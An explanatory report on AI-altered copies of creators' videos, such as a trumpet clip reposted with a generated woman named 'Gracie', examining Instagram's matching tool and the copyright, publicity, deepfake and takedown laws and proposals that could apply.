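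The tool has a procedure for disputes, which could matter if an operator protected the copy before the real creator protected the original. The Facebook version also let creators report a copy the software had missed, through an option called "Can't find a specific match?". That would be useful for reskinned videos, since friends and followers have found most of the known ones.

Meta has also been testing ways for the tool to detect impersonation, according to Social Media Today. These might help the guitarist Larissa Liveir against her impersonators, but they would probably not help Hanas much.

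### Stolen audio or spoken words

Other accounts of the launch describe something more limited than LBC does. LBC makes it sound as if everyone who enrols can have videos with stolen audio taken down, which would fit Hanas's case very well.

Infobae reports that Instagram will start showing creators videos whose spoken words match theirs, even when AI has replaced the pictures. The test was due to begin with a small group in the following weeks and later expand to everyone enrolled. The A.V. Club's *Meta finally gets around to introducing new tools* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson told The Hollywood Reporter that "script detection" was in a "limited test, distinct from the broader protection rollout".

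The spokesperson made clear that enrolled creators got visual matching when the tool launched on Instagram, and that only a small test group would get anything that worked when the pictures had changed. LBC's sentence conflates the two.

Technopolis News' *Instagram extends its anti-repost tool to AI-altered videos* (2026) and Digital Camera World's *I haven’t been this excited about a new Instagram tool in awhile* both describe the test as covering AI videos that reuse a creator's original audio. Matching audio is easily confused with matching words because a copy that keeps someone's speech reuses both, so either description seems accurate. The difference shows only when a copy keeps one without the other. For example, an AI woman who tells a stolen joke in a new voice reuses the words but not the sound, while a copied trumpet solo reuses only sound.

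The phrases "script detection" and "spoken words" suggest that Meta is comparing transcripts. The test may also use sound, but the descriptions don't show that it would recognise music. Meta also hasn't explained how it will tell a copy from a quotation, a comment or a reaction video, which can repeat somebody's exact words for good reasons.

### What each method would find in the Gracie video

No one has published results from running any of these systems on Hanas's video, but what the copy kept and changed gives a fair idea of the evidence they could use.

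Visual matching software can use the dorm room background, the cut from the joke to the trumpet, and all of Hanas's movements, but the copy has a differently shaped woman in a pink dress at the centre of the picture. The match could be strong if Hanas is small enough in the frame, though the software might find too little in common if she fills most of it. The three removed variants changed only the clothing, as far as LBC reports, so software that recognised one of them would probably have recognised the others.

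The original must be in the library first. Hanas's recent repost probably went up before the tool reached Instagram, so it would also count as an older video. Enrolling either video would be equally easy and would protect the same performance. Her account seems to be the kind the tool is meant for, but nobody has reported whether Instagram accepted it.

Sound is the best evidence that a video is a copy. Apart from the changed name, the copy's sound fingerprint should be almost identical to the original's, and the trumpet solo is as useful for matching as the speech. Audible Magic does this kind of matching, but only against a collection of recordings that may never have included a clip Hanas filmed in a dorm room.

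A transcript would match nearly as well for the spoken part, but that part is short, and there is nothing to transcribe once she starts to play. Other people may well have made their own parodies of *The Bachelor* in which they say they are single and can cook and clean, so a cautious system would require more text before flagging a video as a copy.

Transcript matching suits the comedians much better, because a stand-up routine is a few hundred words that nobody else is likely to say in the same order. It would not help with Mari Zaghete's guitar playing or Kjetil Krogstad's dance with a cup of tea, so recognising copies of those videos depends on visual matching.

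If the tool does work, Hanas could hide the brown-haired version herself, without asking thousands of followers to complain about it. She would still have to do this for every new copy, and the tool wouldn't hide copies on TikTok, where some of Aman's ended up.

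## Which laws and reporting routes cover a copy with a different face

Meta decides whether to offer Instagram's matching tool and who gets it, but a creator has rights under copyright law whether or not software detects a copy. No court has ruled on the Gracie video, and Hanas hasn't said that she plans to sue, so how the law applies is open to argument. Still, ordinary copyright law covers most of what the copier took from her. The newer deepfake laws protect her much less, because they mostly depend on the victim being recognisable.

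### The footage

In the United States, copyright protects a video as soon as somebody records it, with no application or fee. The copyright normally belongs to the person who made the video. Hanas filmed herself in her dorm room, as a student rather than an employee, so she almost certainly owns the copyright.

Some of the other copied performers may have a weaker copyright claim than they expect. Meta's *Copyright*, a guide for Facebook and Instagram users, says that people don't necessarily own the copyright in a video they appear in. If a comedy club or a hired camera operator filmed a comedian's set, the club or operator may own the footage, and the comedian may own only the words. Olivia Carter told her personal trainer joke on Jimmy Fallon's show, so a television company presumably owns that footage.

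Replacing the performer doesn't stop a copy from infringing copyright. The owner also has the exclusive right to make derivative works, which are new works based on the original, and Meta's guide warns users that they can infringe copyright even if they have modified the work. The Gracie video keeps almost everything except Hanas's appearance. It shouldn't matter whether the software preserved the original pixels or generated every frame from scratch, because a close enough imitation can also infringe.

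A copier who fought back would probably claim fair use, the American exception that allows some unauthorised copying for purposes such as criticism, teaching and parody. Courts consider the purpose of the new use, the nature of the original, how much was copied and the effect on the original's market. All four count against the Gracie video. It is an advertisement, the original is creative, the copier took nearly everything, and the two videos compete for the same viewers. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a new look or meaning isn't enough by itself when the new version is commercial and serves much the same purpose as the old one. Parody gets more freedom, but it has to comment on the thing it copies. Hanas's joke comments on *The Bachelor*, but the low-cut dress in the copy doesn't seem to comment on her video.

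### The joke, the trumpet and the tune

Copyright protects the words of a joke but not the idea behind it, and very short phrases usually get no protection. In 2017, in a case against television host Conan O'Brien that later settled, a federal judge in California ruled that short topical jokes had only thin protection, so a copy had to be virtually identical to infringe. Hanas's introduction is a few sentences, mostly stock phrases from a dating show. She would have trouble winning a case about those words alone, but she doesn't need to rely on them because the copier also took the footage.

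When an AI woman tells a comedian's joke on an invented set, the comedian can claim only the words. A routine of several hundred words is much easier to protect than a single line. A joke translated into French may still infringe, even if software can no longer match it to the original, because the right to translate a work belongs to its owner.

American law treats the sound in a video as part of the video, so a complaint about the footage also covers the trumpet playing. The law protects this particular recording, so another trumpeter could play the same tune in the same style, in her own dorm room, without infringing Hanas's copyright.

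The tune belongs to whoever wrote it, and LBC doesn't name it. If it was published in the United States before 1931, anyone can use it. If it's newer, its owner could object to the Gracie video too, although the licences that platforms buy from music companies may already cover that use. If Hanas used a protected tune unlawfully, her copyright wouldn't extend to the part of her video that contains it, and she would do better to base a complaint on the opening.

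### How a copyright notice works

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects a platform from paying damages for what its users upload if it meets certain conditions, including removing infringing material promptly after a valid notice and having a policy for closing repeat infringers' accounts. A platform can ignore a notice, but it then risks losing that protection.

The notice must identify the original and the copy, give the sender's contact details, and state that she believes in good faith that nobody authorised the use. She must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that she is the owner or acts for the owner. Meta allows only the owner or someone acting for the owner to file a notice. Hanas's followers couldn't have filed valid copyright reports unless she had authorised them, so nearly all of the thousands of complaints must have gone through the ordinary reporting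 system, which handled Paige Davis's case badly.

According to Meta's *Intellectual Property*, trained staff check the report, ask for anything missing and remove the material if the report is valid, typically within a day. Hanas would need to supply a link to each copy. The report wouldn't stop the operator from uploading the same video again under a new link.

Reporting a copy also means giving up some privacy, because Meta regularly gives the person who posted it the owner's name, an email address and the details of the report. Meta suggests using a general business email address, and a representative can file instead, but the notification still names the owner.

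The operator can reply with a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. The notice must include the operator's name, address and telephone number, and accept the authority of an American court. The platform then restores the video after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has sued. An anonymous operator has little reason to do this for one clip out of dozens. The operator could give false details, but uploading another version would be quicker and wouldn't require a false statement under penalty of perjury.

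An operator could also abuse the system by claiming that Gracie was the original and Hanas the copy. The DMCA makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages, but that does little to deter an operator who can't be found.

Notices could do more to get the whole account closed. Meta can disable repeat infringers, and it lets owners report a complete profile if they believe all of it infringes their rights. Hanas can file notices only for her own videos, but if ten of the other women on the Gracie account each filed one, Meta would have a much stronger reason to close it. Finding another copied creator would therefore help more than recruiting many followers. The account may have survived the loss of three videos because Instagram removed them under its community rules and didn't count them as infringements.

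When the comedian George Brett Olson complained about being copied with AI, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, replied that banning AI content wasn't practical. According to Garbage Day, he added that Instagram should look for a way to deal with AI accounts that copy other people's work outright. Meta already had a repeat infringer policy that it could have used as a first step.

The legal pressure behind that policy may have weakened. In March 2026, the Supreme Court limited the liability of internet service providers for their customers' copyright infringement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the image generator Midjourney is citing the ruling to try to narrow a lawsuit by several film studios. The studios argue that the ruling doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement. If courts apply it broadly, platforms will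 face less legal risk if they ignore a notice. Nothing published so far shows that Meta has become slower to act on notices.

### Suing the operator

A notice can get a copy removed, but Hanas would have to bring a claim to make anyone pay, and the timing of her paperwork would matter a great deal.

American creators must register a work with the US Copyright Office before suing over it in federal court. An owner who registered before the copying started, or within three months of first publishing the work, can ask for statutory damages, which don't require her to prove what she lost. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. The court can also order the copier to pay her lawyers' fees. An owner who registered too late gets neither and has to show her own losses or the copier's profits.

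Nobody has reported whether Hanas registered her video. If she didn't, she might recover very little. Suppose the account made $720 a month, based on the earlier guess at its income, and three of its 36 videos were hers. Dividing that income equally among the videos would give her $60 a month, which wouldn't cover much of a lawyer's fees.

Registering the video now could still help. Hanas couldn't get statutory damages from an operator who had started copying it before registration and carried on, but she could from one who started afterward. Since she keeps reposting the clip, she may well encounter a new operator.

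The copier changed only one word, replacing "Kellin" with "Gracie", and that change might support another claim. US law separately prohibits removing or altering information that identifies a work's author in order to conceal infringement. Damages are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and many courts don't require copyright registration first. A judge might well decide that a name spoken in a joke isn't the kind of information the law covers. A visible watermark, like the one that Aman, the driving instructor, plans to use, would be a clearer case. Software may be able to erase a watermark, but erasing it could give the creator an extra claim in an American court.

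Since 2022, the Copyright Office has run a small-claims tribunal, the Copyright Claims Board, for people who can't afford a federal lawsuit. Fees were $100 when it opened, no lawyer is required, and a creator can file as soon as she has applied for registration. The board can award up to $30,000 in total. If the owner registered late, it can still award statutory damages of up to $7,500 per work.

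But the accused person can opt out within 60 days, which ends the case unless the creator goes to federal court. The board also can't hear a claim against someone who lives outside the United States. Hanas would first have to find out who the operator is.

A copyright owner can ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena that orders a platform to identify an account holder, without filing a lawsuit first. A subpoena to Instagram might produce only a disposable email address. OnlyFans should have an identity document, but the copied videos weren't on OnlyFans, so this kind of subpoena probably wouldn't reach its records. To get them, Hanas would have to sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge for permission to demand them. The company that runs OnlyFans is British, which adds another step. If the records showed that the account holder was in India, where the man behind Emily Hart lives, or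 in Romania, where the account that copied Davis originated, she would have to get a court there to enforce any judgment.

### Her voice without her face

New York's right of publicity is in sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law. A person can sue if someone uses her name, picture or voice in the state for advertising or trade without her written consent. She has one year to sue.

A person may have a claim over a picture even if it doesn't show their face. In *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* (1984), an advertisement showed a mother and daughter bathing, photographed from behind. New York's highest court held that a jury could find them identifiable from their hair, build and posture. But the advertisement showed their own bodies, while Gracie has somebody else's body and keeps only Hanas's movements and the room she moves in. In 2018, the same court accepted that a computer-generated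 figure could count as a person's portrait, but rejected the actress Lindsay Lohan's claim over a video game character because the character wasn't recognisably her. A judge would probably find that Gracie isn't recognisably Hanas either.

Hanas's voice gives her a better claim. Her friend recognised the clip with another woman in it, and the voice must have helped. In a similar case, *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), two voice actors accused an AI company of cloning their voices and selling the clones under invented names. A federal judge in New York let their claims under the Civil Rights Law go forward despite the false names, but this was an early ruling and the actors still had to prove their case.

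The operator would have a fairly good defense against Hanas's voice claim, because federal copyright law overrides some state claims that amount to a complaint about copying a recording. In 2020, the federal appeals court that covers New York rejected a claim on this ground by the rapper 50 Cent, whose recorded voice another rapper had sampled. Most of Gracie's speech is likewise a copied recording of Hanas. The defense is weaker if the court sees the video mainly as an advertisement. It is also weaker for the word "Gracie" if the copier generated it, because Hanas never recorded that word. The word, which lasts half a second, could therefore be the strongest part of her voice claim.

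A New York lawsuit over a model's own likeness may clarify how these rules apply to AI. *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* (2026), a note by the American law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes Francheska Pujols's complaint against the retailer Rainbow USA. Pujols says Rainbow had a licence to use certain photographs and videos of her but went beyond it by making AI-generated images. The dispute is about how far a company can alter a picture before it needs fresh consent. Even a broad win for Pujols would not settle what happens when the alteration removes the person altogether.

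Section 230, a federal statute, could block a suit against Meta under New York law because it generally protects platforms from claims over what their users post. The statute has an exception for intellectual property, but courts disagree on whether that exception includes state publicity rights.

Federal law also prohibits false endorsement, or misleading customers into thinking that somebody sponsors or approves of a product. This doesn't fit the Gracie video well, since the typical viewer doesn't know Hanas is involved. The judge in the Lovo case dismissed the voice actors' false endorsement claim. Hanas objects instead that Gracie takes credit for her work. But in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court refused to let this part of trademark law serve as a general rule against plagiarism, and left such complaints to copyright.

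### Synthetic performers and intimate images

Since June 2026, a New York law has required anyone who produces an advertisement there, and knows that it contains a synthetic performer, to say so conspicuously. The law defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation that gives the impression of a human performance but isn't recognisable as any identifiable real performer. Gracie fits this definition almost exactly, and the video falls under the law because it doesn't show Hanas's face.

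The law requires only a label, so an operator could comply by adding a notice to the copied trumpet video saying that the woman in it is artificial. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, none of which would go to Hanas, and platforms aren't liable for carrying the advertisement. An operator could also argue that a comic reel isn't an advertisement when the link to OnlyFans appears only on the profile.

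The federal Take It Down Act is much stronger, but it covers different material. Since May 2025, it has been a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person, including AI forgeries, without that person's consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

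The Gracie video probably fails every part of the definition. An intimate image has to show nudity or sexually explicit conduct, and LBC describes a woman in a low-cut dress. The later variants were more revealing, but nothing in the report suggests that they showed nudity. The person in the image also has to be identifiable by her face, her likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. If the image is an AI forgery, a reasonable person must also be unable to tell it from a genuine picture of the victim, and nobody would mistake Gracie for Hanas.

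Even if the OnlyFans page contained nude pictures of Gracie, the second and third conditions would exclude them. Hanas would have a stronger claim against a sexually explicit version of the trumpet video itself, because she could argue that her voice and her room identified her. The Act works much better for someone like Kylie Brewer, whose own face appeared on AI-generated nudes.

### The British cases

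Aman lives in London, and the guitarist Sophie Lloyd and the car enthusiast Grace Roberts are British too. British copyright would protect videos they made themselves, again without registration, and a small-claims court can award up to £10,000. Copyright in a film there mainly prevents people from copying the recording itself, not from filming a similar scene, so it could matter how the software works. Software that keeps the original background and sound has plainly copied part of the recording, but copying would be easier to dispute if the software regenerated everything.

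The director of a film can also object to a distorted version that harms her reputation. If Aman directed her own videos, turning a driving instructor into an advertisement for adult content sounds like a reasonable example.

British law gives performers separate rights over recordings of their performances. Lloyd's guitar playing is clearly a musical performance, but giving a driving lesson or walking around at a motor race probably doesn't count as any kind of performance the statute lists.

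Britain has no general right of publicity. A celebrity can sue over a false endorsement but has to show that customers were misled, so Aman would have the same problem as Hanas.

Data protection law is more promising for the students whose real faces stayed in the copies of Aman's lessons. They don't own her footage, so they can't send copyright notices about it. But a recognisable face is personal data, and anyone who uses it to make money needs a lawful reason. The students could demand that the operator delete the videos, ask the platform to remove them and complain to the regulator. Aman could make a similar argument about her voice.

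Intimate-image offences in England and Wales are somewhat wider than the American Act, because they can cover images of a person in underwear. They include sharing intimate images and, since February 2026, creating fake ones of an adult. The image still has to appear to show the person complaining, so the offences don't cover an image of a sexualised blonde stranger. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, but those duties exclude intellectual property offences.

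### The European Union's disclosure rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure of deepfakes since 2 August 2026. This requirement applies to people who use AI professionally, including those outside the EU if their output is used there. Someone who sells subscriptions through an account would have difficulty claiming that it is a private hobby. A separate rule requires generative AI companies to mark their systems' output in a form that computers can read. A 2026 amendment gave companies whose systems were already on the market a few more months to comply with that rule.

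The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than everyday usage does, to include AI-generated or altered material that resembles existing persons, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Gracie doesn't resemble an existing person, but her video shows a real dorm room and a real performance by someone else, so it probably counts as a deepfake under the EU definition.

An EU authority may be able to reach the operator of the Romanian account that copied Davis, but the copy appeared in July, a few weeks before the labelling duty began. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, although no regulator would fine a small operator anything like that much. Like New York's law, the EU law requires a label but doesn't give a creator a way to have the video removed.

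### How well the reporting routes work

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison of reporting routes. The researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nudes to X, then reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all the images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others three weeks later.

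According to 404 Media's *Twitter Acts Fast on Nonconsensual Nudity*, X also temporarily suspended the accounts whose posts it removed after copyright reports, while the other accounts faced no consequences. *What Does It Take to Get Non-Consensual Nudity Removed Online?*, a 2026 article from the University of Michigan's School of Information, quotes Qiwei's conclusion that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies.

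Chance can't explain 25 removals in one group and none in the other, but with only 25 images in each group, the true removal rates could be somewhat less extreme. If X normally removed 90 per cent of such material after a copyright report, it would still remove all 25 images about 7 per cent of the time.

The result also raises doubts about how carefully X checked the complaints. Under American law, a picture generated entirely by AI has no copyright because it has no human author. X apparently removed 25 such pictures because the complaints were made on the right form. That is encouraging for Hanas, who has a real claim, but a false complaint against her original might succeed just as easily.

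Other websites have done much worse. *A Law of One's Own*, by several of the same researchers, examined more than 54,000 copyright notices about intimate material and found that websites had removed fewer than half of the reported links within 60 days.

Reports of nude images have since gained the backing of a federal law, the Take It Down Act, with a 48-hour deadline, so the 2024 result doesn't show how X would handle such a report today. Little has changed for copies that show a clothed woman with an invented face. Hanas still has to choose between reporting them under community rules, which may not cover her problem, and sending a copyright notice, which covers it.

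Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) gives figures on notices of illegal content in the EU from January to June 2025, but it doesn't isolate cases like Hanas's.

| Subject of the notice | Notices | Notices that led to removal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 121,175 | 36,000 | 30% |
| Defamation | 89,722 | 18,326 | 20% |
| Privacy | 54,508 | 6,655 | 12% |
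| Other illegal content | 149,594 | 25,905 | 17% |

Intellectual property notices succeeded most often, but seven in ten still failed to get anything removed. A well-founded notice may have a better chance, because the total includes trademark complaints, and probably many incomplete reports and complaints from people who didn't own the material. The median time before Meta acted was 29 hours across all four categories, close to the "day or less" it advertises for valid copyright reports.

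TorrentFreak's *Facebook Rejects 31% of All Piracy Takedown Requests* gives a much better rate for the first half of 2017, when Facebook received 224,464 copyright requests and removed about 1.8 million items. The two rates come from different sites and count different things, so they don't show that Meta has become stricter.

In the same six months of 2025, Meta removed another 542,064 Instagram posts in the EU for intellectual property infringement on its own initiative, 68 per cent of them through automation. A single notice can cover several posts, but Meta's own searches still seem to remove far more than individual complaints do. This helps a company whose films are already in the matching system, but mostly doesn't help a trumpet player who learns of a copy when a friend calls her.

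The reporting forms may be part of the problem. The European Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta doesn't give users a proper way to report illegal content or challenge its decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta can still answer that accusation, but Davis spent 20 minutes on her ownership report even though she knew which form to use.

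### The AI ModelForge lawsuit

In January 2026, three women identified by their initials sued a group of AI entrepreneurs in Arizona over a business much like the ones that copy performers. The defendants include the influencer Beau Schultz, two other men, and a training business called AI ModelForge. No court has tested the allegations in the women's *Complaint and Petition for Damages*.

The women allege that the men took their photographs from Instagram, used AI to make convincing copies of the women, and sold sexual pictures and chatbot conversations through Fanvue. The men allegedly looked for women with a decent following, but not so large that someone would quickly notice. Ars Technica's *Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds* (2026) reports that one plaintiff, M.G., who had a little over 9,000 followers, was sent a link by one of them to videos of a scantily dressed woman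 with M.G.'s face and tattoos in the same places as hers.

According to the complaint, the men began selling the method in 2025. Customers could buy a 14-day course that started with setting up accounts and ended with "Scaling to $10k a Month". They could also subscribe to CreatorCore, software that the complaint says was producing 500,000 images and videos every 30 days. The sellers claimed to have made more than $4 million from AI influencers, but they had a course to sell, so that figure deserves the same suspicion as the anonymous forum post about $20,000 a month.

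The women's claims include negligence and product liability. They argue that the course and the software are dangerous products, and that harm to people like them was foreseeable. They say CreatorCore's terms required users to get consent, while the course taught people to use a stranger's photographs. The complaint also names Fal, which hosted the AI models, and Phyziro, which processed the payments.

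That choice of defendants could matter to reskinned creators because a hosting company and a payment processor are easier to find than the person who runs the Gracie account. The complaint alleges that the payment company Stripe objected to CreatorCore's sexual images of real women, that ten other processors refused the business, and that the software shut down until Phyziro accepted the business. If so, the payment companies' refusals temporarily stopped the copying without a court order.

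But the women's case depends on a resemblance that Hanas's copier removed. They say the copies are indistinguishable from them, that employers and strangers now see them differently, and that men may believe they have had sexual conversations with them. Hanas couldn't claim any of that about Gracie. Her copyright claim is stronger than theirs, because her copier reused an entire video, while a picture generated from several photographs may not closely copy any one of them. The Arizona court also may not accept that a course or an image generator is a dangerous product, because product liability law developed largely around physical injuries.

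Court records listed no response from any defendant when The Independent published *Arizona women sue startup coach for allegedly using their photos* in February 2026. No ruling seems to have been reported since.

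## The dispute over new rights and platform duties

Copyright already covers most of what the copier took from Hanas, but she has to find each copy, fill in the right form and start again when the next version appears. Instagram says better software and less promotion for copiers will help. Performers' groups and some legislators want new rights over a person's voice and appearance, but their critics expect those rights to lead to the removal of a lot of lawful video. The question for Hanas is whether any of these measures would have stopped the Gracie video, or at least got it removed sooner.

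### What Instagram says it will do

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, discussed AI content in general in a 20-slide post at the end of 2025. According to Social Media Today's *Instagram Chief Outlines the Challenges of AI Content*, he expected that it would become indistinguishable from human work and that labeling would not keep up. Instagram would therefore try to verify authentic content, promote original creators and tell users more about who is behind each account, something Hanas still doesn't know about Gracie's.

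He became more specific in October 2026, after the comedians complained. He rejected a ban on AI content because it will get harder to identify and some of it is good, according to La Opinión's *Los deepfakes con IA ya son un problema serio para Instagram*. *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes him from a weekly Q&A: "We do not throttle the reach of AI content just for being AI content." He said Instagram's ranking is supposed to show people what they like, whoever or whatever made it. By that standard, Instagram did nothing wrong in recommending the Gracie video, because many people evidently liked it.

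Mosseri treats copying as a separate problem. La Opinión reports that he didn't yet know what to do about copying that copyright doesn't cover, such as stolen jokes. This affects some of the comedians but not Hanas, because whoever copied her took the whole recording.

The writer at Social Media Today thinks Mosseri is making excuses. Meta is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and wants people to use its tools, which gives him a strong reason to call the flood of AI content unavoidable. That may well explain his claim, but it doesn't show that a ban would work, and detectors make too many mistakes to enforce one fairly. Most of the copied creators want something narrower than a ban. Julia Jasunas, the comedian whose roommate joke was given to an AI-generated woman, told AFP, in the report carried by The Standard, that platforms have the technology, power and money for stricter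 rules and a duty to introduce them. Software should be able to recognise a copy of a known video more easily than AI content in general, because it has an original to compare the copy with.

Instagram's main response so far is its matching tool, which began covering videos on the platform in November. Technopolis News reports that Meta is also looking at ways to limit the reach of accounts that repeatedly use AI to repost other people's work, but the company hasn't announced a rule.

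Mosseri's other idea is to verify real footage. A camera could use a secret key to sign each video file, so that anyone could later check that the file came from that camera and hadn't changed. This might help with news footage, but Hanas filmed her video more than five years ago, and nobody can add a camera's signature afterwards. The missing signature on Gracie's version would also prove very little as long as most genuine videos lack one too. Once somebody notices that the two videos match, Instagram can tell from its own records that Hanas posted hers years earlier, without needing a signature.

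### Less reach for accounts that copy

Instagram already has a rule against accounts that copy other people's posts, and it should have caught Gracie's. Since 2024, Instagram has not recommended accounts that mainly re-upload other people's reels. Instagram (2026) extended the rule to photos and multi-picture posts on 30 April. An account can become eligible for recommendation again when most of its recent posts over a 30-day period are original.

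A post can count as original if the uploader has made "material edits" to somebody else's work. Instagram's *Everything you need to know about original content* suggests that the uploader hasn't added enough if the post would be virtually the same without their contribution. Without Gracie, the trumpet video would still contain Hanas's complete performance, so the copy should fail this test. But the edits Instagram lists as too slight are ones like borders, watermarks and speed changes, and replacing the whole performer is a much bigger change. A moderator could decide either way in good faith. Instagram could settle this by adding a sentence saying that a new face or body doesn't make someone else's video original.

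The rule for reels didn't keep the copies from going viral, though it was about two years old when LBC reported on the Gracie account. Instagram's software may not have recognised the videos as copies, or it may have accepted the new woman as an edit.

Stricter enforcement would have limits. Suppose the account posted 30 copied reels and 31 newly generated pictures of Gracie in a month. If Instagram accepted the pictures as the operator's own creations, most of the posts would be original and the account could stay in recommendations. Losing recommendations would slow the account's growth, but the rule wouldn't affect what its 90,000 existing followers see.

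Instagram says that 75 per cent of its recommendations in the United States now come from original posts. That figure depends on Instagram's ability to recognise copies. If its software classified Gracie's video as original, the video counted towards the 75 per cent.

Creators object that they still have to do most of the finding and reporting. George Brett Olson says Meta didn't respond to his many reports, according to The A.V. Club. When the matching tool launched, Mosseri said, "We will not get everything right at first". The tool does some of the searching, but only for creators who qualify and enrol.

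### The British case for a new right

Equity, the British performers' union, wants new laws against the unauthorised use of performers' work by AI, and has campaigned on this issue since 2022. Louder, drawing on the BBC, reports that the union considers copyright law inadequate and out of date. Its main complaint is that British performers have rights over recordings of their performances but not over imitations that software builds from scratch.

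That gap exists, but reskinning mostly falls outside it. The copies of Sophie Lloyd's guitar videos reuse her recorded playing, which existing law already protects. A right against imitation would help her if the copier regenerated everything, including the sound. Otherwise it would give her another good claim, but she still couldn't find the copier.

In *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, Bosher (2026), of Brunel University of London, makes the fullest academic argument for a new right. Bosher proposes that everyone in Britain should automatically have a right over their own personality. It would sit within copyright law, last until 70 years after death and include exceptions for freedom of expression. Nobody could give it up, even by signing a contract.

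Bosher finds that each existing British law covers only part of the problem. When the singer Rihanna sued Topshop for putting her face on a T-shirt, the court said that English law did not recognise image rights. She won anyway, because she trades on her image and shoppers were likely to think she had approved the shirt. A driving instructor whose voice is used for an AI-generated woman would struggle to prove anything similar.

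Bosher groups the harms of deepfakes under disinformation, demeaning content and the loss of creative work. Bosher cites an Equity survey in which 65 per cent of performers, and 93 per cent of audio artists, saw AI as a threat to their employment. Bosher also discusses the researchers Jacobsen and Simpson's argument that pornographic deepfakes do harm even when nobody believes them, because they present women as passive objects of male desire. Hanas's complaint about being sexualised is similar.

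But the proposed right may not cover a real harm. A personality right protects features that belong to a particular person, and Gracie's face and body don't belong to Hanas. Gracie's voice does, so Hanas might have a claim over the spoken introduction. Aman, who talks throughout her lessons, would have a stronger claim. If a guitarist never speaks and the copier replaces her face, she could base a claim only on how she moves.

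### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would create the first federal right in the United States over digital replicas of a person's voice or visual likeness. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, writes that the bill would make people and companies liable for making or distributing an unauthorised replica, and that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 24 June, according to *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a page from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association. The full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it since.

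Whether it covers Gracie depends on how the committee's version, published on the US government site GovInfo, defines a digital replica. A replica must be newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic and "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". Either the individual didn't perform in the recording, or they did and somebody materially altered the "fundamental character" of their performance or appearance.

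The part about altered performances seems to fit Hanas's case closely. She did perform, and the copier changed her appearance completely and turned a joke about dating shows into an advertisement. But the replica must also be identifiable as her. Replacing a performer more thoroughly makes the change in appearance clearer, but it also makes her harder to identify by that appearance.

Hanas could still base a claim on her voice, which people who know her can probably identify. But most of the copied speech seems to be her original recording, and the bill excludes some electronic reproduction and sampling from its definition. In earlier versions, that exclusion covered only uses the copyright owner had authorised. If the 2026 bill keeps that limit, the copier can't use the exclusion as a defence. Hanas could then argue that the whole video is an altered version of her performance, in her identifiable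 voice. A court might agree, although the defendant would answer that most of the voice wasn't newly created.

Movements are even harder to fit within the definition, which refers to voice and visual likeness but not to how someone holds a trumpet or tilts her head. A very famous way of moving might count as part of a person's likeness, but few people outside Hanas's audience would recognize hers.

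If the Act applied, Instagram would have to do more of the work. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, reports that to be protected from liability, platforms would need to have a policy on repeat violators and remove reported replicas quickly. Some would also have to remove other uploads that match a "digital fingerprint" of the reported one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) requires a fingerprint to be unique to a specific piece of material, so that a false match is practically impossible.

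That caution protects lawful videos, but it can also leave altered copies online. A fingerprint of the video of Gracie in a pink dress would catch a re-upload of the same file, but it wouldn't have to catch a version with her in a skimpier dress. Hanas would probably have needed a separate notice for each of the three versions that came down.

The right would also have come too late for Hanas. It would start 180 days after the bill became law, so even if the president had signed the bill on the day of the committee vote, the right would have taken effect on 15 December 2026, weeks after she found the copies.

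Another American bill, the Defiance Act, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or distribute them. UA.News' *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill* reports that the Senate passed it in January 2026 and that the House hadn't voted on it. The bill wouldn't help Hanas any more than the Take It Down Act does.

### Denmark's broader approach

The Danish government proposed in 2025 to put similar protection into copyright law. Its draft would let anyone object to realistic digital imitations of their physical characteristics, such as their face or voice, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death. A separate rule for performers covered realistic digital imitations of a performance.

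The Danish rule for performers fits Hanas better than anything in the NO FAKES Act because it covers her performance as well as how she looks and sounds. She could argue that Gracie imitates her trumpet performance in every detail. The operator could reply that the performance is a copy, not an imitation, but that would amount to admitting ordinary copyright infringement. Danish law would apply only to what people can see in Denmark, so it wouldn't require Instagram to remove the video in New York.

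The government had planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, but news coverage sometimes makes its status seem clearer than it is. In Digiday's *The Rundown*, published that summer, an AI executive describes the Nordic countries as places "where you own your likeness", but the article calls the Danish measure a push to fight deepfakes, which sounds more like a campaign than a law in force. It is safer to treat the measure as a proposal.

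### What the critics fear

The Senate committee's vote was unanimous, but according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns, and the Democrat Alex Padilla pointed to the burden on platforms.

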